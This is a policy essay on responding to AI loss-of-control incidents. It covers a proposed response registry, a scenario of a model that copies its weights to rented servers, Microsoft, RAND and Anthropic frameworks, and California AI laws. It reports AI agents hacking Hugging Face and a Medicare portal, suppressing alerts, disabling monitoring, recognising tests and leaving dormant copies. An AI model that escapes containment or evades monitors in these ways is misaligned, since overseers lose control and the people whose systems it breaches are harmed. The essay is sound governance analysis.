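Governments can also fail to report a nuclear accident at all. The Soviet Union admitted the Chernobyl accident in 1986 only after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout, two days after the explosion. Countries agreed on an early notification treaty that year, but when monitoring stations across Europe detected a harmless level of radioactive ruthenium in 2017, no country accepted responsibility for the release. The stations could detect the ruthenium without anyone's cooperation. A copied model gives off nothing comparable, so outsiders depend much more on the developer or cloud provider to tell them about it.

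In the United States, a lead agency works with the owners and operators in each sector of critical infrastructure, such as the Department of Energy for energy and the Department of Health and Human Services for hospitals. Companies do not always contact these agencies in a crisis. After criminals attacked the Colonial Pipeline in May 2021, the company contacted the FBI. The acting head of the federal cybersecurity agency CISA told senators that Colonial had not contacted his agency directly and probably would not have. Weeks later, the government ordered major pipeline operators to report attacks within 12 hours.

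Lead agencies divide responsibility for incidents by sector, as AI companies divide it by hazard. If a stolen model running on a cloud provider's servers attacked a hospital, CISA would lead the response for the provider and the health department would lead it for the hospital, so someone would still have to be in charge of both agencies.

### A registry of response plans

Mengesha wants to combine the useful parts of these arrangements in a Scenario Response Registry, run by a public authority. An independent panel would write a library of scenarios, including some that involve more than one type of hazard. AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan for the scenarios that concern them. Each plan would specify what triggers action, what the organisation will do, and what staff, money or equipment it has set aside.

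The plans would follow one format and carry a date, so that reviewers could compare them, look for gaps and duplicated work, and suggest changes. The organisations would then test the plans in drills, and the panel would revise the scenarios after each drill or real incident. Companies already keep registers of known risks, but Mengesha's version would cover failures that have not yet happened and show each organisation's plans to the others.

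He suggests several incentives for filing good plans. A government could give companies with better plans lighter regulation, access to public computing power or a chance to bid for public contracts. A filer might also put up a bond, which it would lose if it failed to act when the trigger in its plan was met. But a basic registry would need only some scenarios, willing participants, a body to review the plans and regular tabletop exercises.

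### One escaped model, three plans

Suppose a model has copied its weights out of its developer's network and is running on servers that somebody rented with stolen payment details. The developer has seen a large, unexplained transfer of data but does not know what it contained. Three organisations might have filed these invented plans:

| | AI developer | Cloud provider | Government agency |
|---|---|---|---|
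| If | Logs show a large transfer that could contain model weights | The developer confirms that a named account is running its model | The developer confirms that a copy is outside its control |
| Then | Within 1 hour, ask the provider for the account's records, to check whether the model is there | Within 15 minutes, cut the servers off; within 1 hour, delete everything on them | Within 4 hours, hold a joint call; within 24 hours, warn other cloud providers |
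| With | Six engineers on call and a tool that recognises the model's weights | A security team on duty day and night | A duty officer and a list of contacts at each company |

Each plan looks sensible on its own, but together they leave all three organizations waiting. The developer needs the provider's records to confirm the escape. The provider protects its customers' privacy and won't act or share records without confirmation. The agency is also waiting for confirmation. All three could follow their plans while the copy keeps running, which is the paralysis Mengesha predicts.

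If the developer confirmed the escape, the provider would delete the servers' contents within an hour, and at least some of that deletion would happen before the agency held its call. The deleted files might have been the only record of where the model sent further copies. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, warns that a contained system could leave dormant copies on other devices and start again when the restrictions end. He therefore separates containment, which stops the incident, from neutralisation, which removes the threat before responders lift the restrictions.

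A reviewer with all three plans could find both problems in an afternoon. The provider could agree to isolate servers on reasonable suspicion, keep a sealed copy of the contents, and check it with the developer's tool without handing over a customer's files. It would delete the originals only after confirmation. The agency could also start its call on suspicion. Isolation can have a lower threshold than deletion because it is easy to reverse if the alarm is false, while deletion is permanent.

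### Plans for show and other objections

Companies might file impressive plans that they cannot or will not carry out. Mengesha acknowledges this risk and proposes drills, audits and bonds. Drills are probably the best of these, because an organisation can be sincere and still fail. Landymore (2026) reports in *Microsoft Declares “Code Red” After Disastrous Outage* that during a Microsoft outage in November 2026, engineers exchanged more than 11,000 messages in 11 chats while looking for data scattered across systems. A cloud provider that promised to isolate a server in 15 minutes would need to practise doing so.

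Bonds could make the plans worse, because a company that loses money whenever it misses its own trigger will want to write one that is vague or almost impossible to meet. The old version of Anthropic's policy created a similar incentive not to declare a threshold crossed. Reviewers could reduce the problem by proposing the triggers themselves and paying companies for good performance in drills, including for admitting that a plan failed.

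A full registry might also give everyone false confidence. The scenarios may miss the crisis that happens, and a minister may assume that a filed plan has been tested. Mengesha wants people to treat the plans as material for further learning, which is good advice but easy for busy officials to ignore. Surprise changes in a drill would help more. An organiser could remove the main contact halfway through, or announce that a second cloud provider has found a copy, and see which parts of the plan still work.

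Secrecy is a harder problem, because a thief, or a capable model, could learn from a detailed plan how long it has before somebody acts. Mengesha suggests publishing the scenarios but restricting the responses to the organisations involved and the authority. This is sensible for most details, although a restricted registry is harder for outsiders to check. Gruetzemacher adds that credible containment measures might deter an AI system from trying to take control. If he is right, governments would want others to know that strong plans exist, but not how they work.

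Rival companies and countries have reasons to conceal what their models can do, so a global registry is unlikely soon. Mengesha proposes starting within one country, among a group of companies, or between allies such as the United States and Britain, with procedures that others could join later. He argues that even partial coordination reduces uncertainty for participants. This approach works well for accidents at participating companies, but less well against a thief, who can rent servers in a country that has not joined.

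Participants might also try to control the scenarios. A developer would prefer scenarios in which its own models behave well, and an agency might prefer ones that justify a larger budget. Mengesha's panel would rotate its members to limit this. But many people who understand frontier models work for a few companies, so the panel would also need hospital managers, network engineers and others who would have to deal with the consequences.

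A registry cannot make organisations keep their word without some means of enforcement. Mengesha replies that an imperfect arrangement now is better than a perfect one later, because institutions need practice. The record of the health regulations partly supports him. Countries missed signals and ignored advice, but they had named contacts and a procedure they could improve. The main danger is that governments might use a weak registry as an excuse to postpone binding rules.

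### Proposals from Chatham House, RAND and Microsoft

Wilkinson and colleagues at Chatham House focus more on the political opportunity that follows a crisis. They think rivalry between the United States and China makes strong international rules nearly impossible at present, but that a disaster could change this quickly. They therefore argue that governments should draft treaties now and keep them ready. For example, the United States had a draft on phasing down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerant gases, years before countries adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016.

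They also want governments to prepare emergency powers that take effect under defined conditions and remain subject to the courts. AI safety institutes would have a formal role in crises, with rapid-response teams working across borders, and officials would have hotlines like the one between Washington and Moscow. These proposals would fill a gap in Mengesha's registry, which lets an agency file a plan without the legal power to carry it out.

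Wilkinson and colleagues conclude from the 2008 financial crisis and other cases that a crisis is most likely to lead to lasting rules when it harms all the major powers equally, has a clear cause, and falls in a field with trusted experts and existing institutions. Many AI incidents would not meet these conditions. Other governments could treat a break-in at one country's health agency as that country's problem. Weaknesses in common cryptography come much closer to meeting the conditions, because every country uses it and cryptographers are well organised. Wilkinson and colleagues call their approach "explicitly second-best", and it would be risky to rely on a disaster that meets the conditions.

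In a 2025 RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues found no clear threshold for when a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response, and no consensus on the best warning signs. They recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition of these incidents and on criteria for detecting them. They also recommend that developers prepare and rehearse procedures for raising the alarm, and that governments consider mandatory reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

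Gruetzemacher's framework covers part of the response. For accidents, such as AI agents interacting faster than people can follow, he recommends automatic circuit-breakers like those that halt trading on stock exchanges. If a system is deliberately resisting control, he recommends escalating measures, from isolating particular machines to shutting down networks and, in the most extreme case, power supplies. Circuit-breakers seem the obvious place to begin. *Microsoft's AI safety framework treats AI agents as insider risks* (Zorz, 2026) cites Canadian guidance that attributes seven of eight documented containment incidents to a badly configured sandbox. The larger shutdowns could kill people who depend on electricity, so nobody should authorise one without extensive preparation.

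Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (8 December 2026) proposes laws covering some of the same ground. Microsoft wants a single place for companies to report incidents, with protocols and exercises for both companies and governments. Countries would agree on what a report should contain and name a contact for cross-border emergencies. Cloud providers would have to check who is renting very large amounts of computing power. This might catch the account with stolen payment details before the copy could use it.

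Microsoft also wants governments to strengthen likely targets between a breakthrough at the frontier and its wider spread. The UK's AI Security Institute estimates, according to Zorz, that leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, are four to seven months behind the closed frontier in cyber capability. That is enough time to repair important software but not to replace a hospital's computers, so preparation for slower work like this has to begin before the breakthrough.

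Under the plan, a company that deploys another company's model would generally have 72 hours after confirming a critical incident to send the government an initial notice. Zorz lists the incidents the plan would cover: theft of model weights, containment failures with consequences for national security, and safeguard failures that substantially cause significant harm to others. This threshold is high enough that OpenAI's break-in at the Australian Medicare portal might not have met it, since nobody found that the agent had seen patient records. The 72 hours also start only when the company confirms the incident, so a company that investigates slowly gains time. The health regulations handle this better by setting a separate deadline for the assessment.

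Microsoft sells cloud services and AI agents, and rules requiring careful customer checks may suit a large company better than a small competitor. Its proposals are still among the most practical, partly because they would give outsiders somebody to call. But Microsoft's joint protocols might not reveal to a developer that it and its cloud provider are both waiting for the same confirmation, unless somebody compared their plans.

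### What exists now

Most of this has not been put into practice. *Microsoft Urges Congress to Pass AI Safety Legislation in Early 2027* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports the timetable Microsoft hopes for, but Congress has not adopted the plan. Mengesha's registry is also only a proposal.

Some laws and official frameworks cover parts of the problem. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) cites California's SB 53 among several recent legal texts that address loss of control. SB 53 gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office, and 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), a 2025 update to an official Chinese AI safety framework added preventing loss of control as a principle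 and called for more agreement on tackling it together. Neither requires a developer to compare its plan with a cloud provider's.

Specialists have also written competing guides. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* rates severity on a numbered scale, where level 5 means that control has fundamentally broken down and little can contain the harm. Gruetzemacher uses three classes, numbered 0 to 2. One agency could therefore treat a "level 2" warning as a fairly early problem, while another treats it as a reason to cut the power. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, has published a framework for responding to AI incidents. However, Hengesbaugh (2026) writes in *Thought for the week*, a column for privacy professionals, that not many organisations have updated their crisis plans for AI.

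*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise in which participants played a committee of the US National Security Council and recommended a response to an AI crisis. One developer, one cloud provider and one government agency could run a similar exercise without a treaty or new law. They could begin by checking whether any of them would wait for another to confirm an emergency before acting.

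## Checking a company's policy from outside

Someone checking a scaling policy from outside has to ask both whether the company followed it and whether it was adequate. Anthropic broke a sensible rule of its own when it left its biological weapons filters off for its contractors. It seems to have followed its policy when it declared its automated-research threshold met in November, but the policy required very little. OpenAI apparently broke no rule in its framework by waiting four weeks to tell Australia about the Medicare breach.

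Compliance with a policy is easier to check than the policy's adequacy, provided that the policy is specific. Anyone can see whether Anthropic publishes each change to its RSP by the day the change takes effect, as it promises. An auditor with the company's records could check whether at least 200 employees received the full Risk Report. But a company can improve its compliance record by promising less. Judging adequacy requires technical knowledge and a standard other than the company's own text, and experts can disagree about that standard.

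### What Anthropic lets outsiders review

About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to check whether it followed the RSP's main procedures. The review covers only procedure, "not substantive outcomes", and Anthropic does not promise to publish the result. A reviewer could confirm that the right two executives had approved the February Risk Report without asking whether the risk from biological weapons was really "very low". A reviewer who read the paperwork but did not test the filters might not have found the missing filters either.

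External reviews of Risk Reports are meant to assess adequacy. Anthropic picks the reviewers after consulting its board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them. The reviewing organisation, the people doing the review and their superiors cannot have a financial stake in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also cannot have a relative, partner or housemate at the company. Anthropic wants reviewers with reasons to be candid, so it rules out teams that depend "entirely" on AI companies for their revenue and reputation, though a group that got most of its income from them might still qualify.

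In a full review, Anthropic may withhold from the reviewers only what it must to obey the law or protect its legal rights. It can remove much more from the public version, including trade secrets and information that could help an attacker, but it must disclose that each redaction exists. Reviewers comment on whether the redactions are reasonable and whether any conceal something important to a disagreement.

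Anthropic may divide a report among reviewers by expertise, as long as at least one of them sees each section. This is practical because few people can assess both pathogens and network security. But like sorting risks by hazard, it could leave interactions between risks unexamined, since no reviewer has to read the whole report and consider how a cyberattack might affect the risks in the biology section.

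The timing also limits what a review can do. Reviewers get the report within a week of the board receiving it, and Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days. By then, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved the report and the plans that depend on it. A critical review could embarrass them into changing their decisions, but it would not delay anything. Anthropic hopes future reviews will be complete before the board's review. METR's review of the August report, which the policy did not require, appeared 83 days after it.

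Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. They could raise objections much earlier, because they can ask about a decision while staff are still discussing it, and they might notice that a filter isn't running. Amodei committed Anthropic to this arrangement in the autumn without waiting for competitors, and the company has begun working with such evaluators. However, version 3.4 of the RSP has no rule about them, so Anthropic could end the arrangement without amending its policy.

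Evaluators also have to stay on good terms with the companies they evaluate. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) quotes Rif Saurous of METR, who told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to keep AI companies willing to work with them. An auditor who wants to be invited back may soften a criticism without being asked to.

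### When staff speak up

Employees can see problems that outside evaluators miss. Anthropic promises to investigate their reports of possible breaches promptly, to protect the employees who make them from retaliation, and to update the board on the reports every quarter, including those it could not substantiate. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. These promises do not specify how much confidential detail an employee may give to an outside evaluator.

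That question may have been central to a dispute at OpenAI. On 9 October 2026, the company announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) includes both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

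Korbak said he was told he was fired for the way he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said nobody had given him further details. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems possible to monitor. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The letter also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let in outside safety monitors.

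Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not disclosed what information was involved. A company must be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, even if they work on safety. But if Korbak's account is accurate, he lost his job over his contact with an evaluator that OpenAI had invited, and his former colleagues will probably tell METR less. They might hold back even if OpenAI's account is accurate, since they may not know what they were allowed to share either. OpenAI and METR could have reduced the risk by agreeing in writing, before the investigation began, on what staff could share.

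California law gives limited help here. The state's frontier AI law, SB 53, protects employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. They may report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the power to act. Safety researchers would probably qualify, but the list of people they may tell does not include private evaluators such as METR. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who was eligible. The law also leaves out contractors, although the 50,000 people using Anthropic's models without filters were well placed to notice that something was wrong.

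### What the law demands

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027. In the European Union, companies can sign a voluntary code of practice to show that they meet the AI Act's binding rules for the most capable general-purpose models. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce those rules with fines.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code and AI Act |
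|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a policy | Publish a framework, and any significant change within 30 days | Much the same as California | Give the full framework to the EU's AI Office, and publish a summary where this helps to manage the risk |
| Following it | The state can fine a developer for breaking its own framework | The same | Signatories must carry out their framework, and the AI Office can ask for evidence |
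| Reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who sets capability thresholds | The developer | The developer | The developer, but it must cover four named risks |

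Illinois has a similar law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. None of them limits how dangerous a model may be. An earlier version of New York's bill would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law omits this ban.

The EU goes further than the states. Companies that sign its code must assess the risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They must define levels for each risk and decide whether the risk is acceptable before going ahead. This is probably why OpenAI has tiers for manipulation and loss of control in its legal framework but no thresholds for them in its Preparedness Framework. As a last resort, the Commission can also restrict or recall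 a model under the AI Act, a power that the New York and California laws don't give those states.

The state laws mostly require a company to follow what it has written, which makes a bold promise riskier than a vague one. Anthropic complies with SB 53 through a separate document, so it could break its RSP without automatically breaking the law. SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. That exception would probably cover Anthropic's mistaken "very low" rating.

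For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, or 0.01 per cent of revenue, while the EU's is $300 million. A large developer could treat the Californian fine as a minor expense, although the bad publicity might harm it more.

### SB 53 after a year

ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) pointed out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state would have to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. California has since passed two laws on auditing, but *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) explains that neither requires a developer to hire an auditor. One creates a voluntary scheme of approved auditors, and the other creates a register of auditors starting in 2029, though Governor Gavin Newsom has told agencies to speed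 up both.

The Hugging Face break-in exposed a different gap, in SB 53's reporting rule. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state did not consider the incident serious enough for the rule to apply. Most incidents that developers must report involve death or injury, and a model can break into another company without hurting anyone. State officials also could not widen the definition themselves. According to FPF's *California’s SB 53*, earlier drafts would have let the attorney general update the definitions, but under the final law a state department can only recommend changes to the legislature.

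California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He calls the company a "public nuisance" under state law, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). He wants a court to make it change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that he also accuses it of stonewalling state investigations. OpenAI answered that Bonta was singling it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified, and that it had published detailed technical and independent reports since the Hugging Face hack.

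The suit may do something that SB 53 cannot, because a court could find OpenAI's precautions inadequate even if the company had followed its own framework. But courts are slow and usually act after the harm. Bonta also used OpenAI's disclosures against it, including its report that agents had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, and other companies may decide to disclose less as a result. A wider legal duty to report would reduce this problem, because a company could no longer protect itself by keeping quiet.

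Ziosi and colleagues view SB 53 more favourably in their Carnegie report. They call it "a critical first step" and see it as a way to gather evidence for later laws. They still want California to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and respond to recursive self-improvement. These requests largely overlap with ARI's complaint. After the break-in, it is hard to argue that the state can rely on the current rules to learn about the most important events.

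Independent reviewers are also hard to find. After contributing to the Carnegie report, one writer joined Anthropic, another joined the state office that receives incident reports, and an adviser joined OpenAI. These moves show how few people are available to write, apply and check the rules, though they don't discredit the report.

None of these laws requires a developer to agree on a joint response with a cloud provider or a hospital. They mainly require it to inform a regulator, so even a quick report might not reach those who need it. If New York's 72-hour deadline had applied to OpenAI from 12 August, when it had a record of the Medicare breach, the report would have been due 26 days before OpenAI emailed Services Australia. But OpenAI would have sent the report to New York, and the Australian agency would have benefited only if somebody had passed the news on. The breach also might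 not have counted as a reportable incident.

### Microsoft's mandatory tests

Microsoft wants governments to test the most advanced models before release, in addition to tests by the companies and independent assessors. Governments would set the safety standards and make the final decision. This would considerably strengthen control over each company's releases, because a company could no longer approve its own release based on an argument that had convinced only its own staff. Microsoft also wants governments to limit autonomous AI research, with stricter limits as models work with less human direction.

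A test before release would not have prevented the Medicare breach, though, because the agent was internal. Government testers would also face models that recognise tests, and most would need far more staff and computing power than they have now. If they lacked time, they would have to delay releases or approve models they had barely examined. Microsoft suggests saving time by building on standards that the industry is already developing. This is practical, but a sceptic could object that companies would then have a large part in writing the rules they have to meet.

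Of the proposals here, Microsoft's does the most for global adaptability because it combines testing with incident reporting, joint exercises and cross-border contacts. Microsoft also proposes that high-consequence systems have a "safety brake" outside the model that can pause or isolate them. Such a brake could stop an AI agent while people argued about what it was doing, provided the agent was still running somewhere the brake could reach.

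### Amodei's speed limits

Amodei proposes five elements for a law. Developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to testing and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The government would impose speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and would pace the frontier by slowing the most advanced work enough for safety measures to keep up. He opposes a complete pause because he thinks it is infeasible, would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and would delay AI's benefits.

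Most of this strengthens local gating, but the limits on pace would apply it to every developer at once. That addresses the objection that led Anthropic to withdraw its own promise, since a careful company would no longer have to stop alone. The proposal does less to improve the response to a crisis, though Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety and welcomes White House steps towards a hotline between the two countries for reporting AI incidents. A hotline would be useful even without a treaty, but the people at each end would need to know what they could ask the other side to do.

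People who oppose any slowdown can point out that an American law would not bind foreign competitors. Amodei's answer is to keep export controls on advanced technology while seeking an agreement with China. Other critics distrust Amodei himself. He writes that Anthropic influences other companies most when it leads the industry, and acknowledges that leading also speeds the field up. A limit on the pace of development could help the current leader stay ahead, so the leader should not set the details alone. This is a reason to examine his proposal closely, but not to reject such limits.

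### California's shutdown power and new bills

On 18 November, Governor Newsom published recommendations that state agencies had drawn up with four outside experts. Under the central change, described in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the state rather than companies would set minimum standards, with independent testing during training, development and deployment. California would then have a standard for judging whether a company's policy was adequate, as well as whether the company had followed it. Because testing would start during training, it could also cover models that a company never releases.

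The state would license auditors and might assign them to companies. If the state assigns the work, an auditor's next job won't depend on pleasing the last company, which should remove much of the soft pressure Saurous described. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that dozens of countries want mandatory audits, so who hires the auditor will matter well beyond California.

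Other recommendations would help officials respond to a crisis. Developers would report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees. Officials could order an emergency shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous model, and developers would have to show they could carry one out. But a shutdown order would have little effect on a stolen copy running abroad. It could also cut off hospitals or banks that relied on the model, so officials would need to know who those users were and what they would do without it.

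According to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026), AVERI, a non-profit that works on auditing frontier AI, asked Newsom to call a special session or use his existing powers. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation in January. Anthropic welcomed the report's contribution to the debate on independent evaluation. Moses expects more resistance to the shutdown power, because AI companies tend to oppose letting governments control when their models run.

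Legislators introduced AB 1 and other bills on 7 December. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises AB 1 as SB 53 with embedded evaluators and real enforcement. The bill would treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk, and it provides for emergency shutdowns and a state preparedness centre. It therefore addresses both control of one company's releases and the response to wider crises, although the centre would have to do more than collect reports to help much in one.

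SB 27 is more aggressive and focuses on gating. It would limit the share of computing power that a developer can use for AI research and development, require minimum spending on safety and security, and make companies wait before using a new model in that research. The delay would create the internal gate that Anthropic's RSP lacks, at the point where a misaligned model could first interfere with its successor. The state could also limit the speed of progress or, potentially, how capable models may become.

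The limit on computing power is harder to get right. An OpenAI employee known as Roon supports other parts of SB 27 but worries about setting the limit as a share of a company's computing power. Under a 20 per cent limit, a company with a million chips could use 200,000 for research, or 400,000 if it bought another million. Even a limit that halved the computing power for research might slow algorithmic progress less than its supporters expect. If the rate of progress rises with the square root of that computing power, as Cotra assumed, it would fall by only about 29 per cent. A company that had doubled its rate of progress would still be improving its algorithms about 1.4 times as fast as before the doubling.

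Mowshowitz endorses both bills. A year ago he would not have endorsed one like SB 27, because he feared that officials would apply it badly or too aggressively. He changed his mind because he thinks recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. He expects some opponents to argue that the bills protect the largest companies from competition, but he considers this objection weak because the main restrictions would apply only to those companies.

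The federal government may be a bigger obstacle. Moses notes that a Justice Department taskforce is targeting California's AI laws, and that any binding safety requirement would face federal pushback. Time is also short. A California bill normally takes effect in the January after it passes, unless two-thirds of legislators vote to make it urgent or the state finds another faster route, so a bill passed in 2027 would usually apply from January 2028. If Anthropic keeps improving its models at the pace METR estimated in October, by then it will have made further progress that would have taken about two years at its earlier rate.
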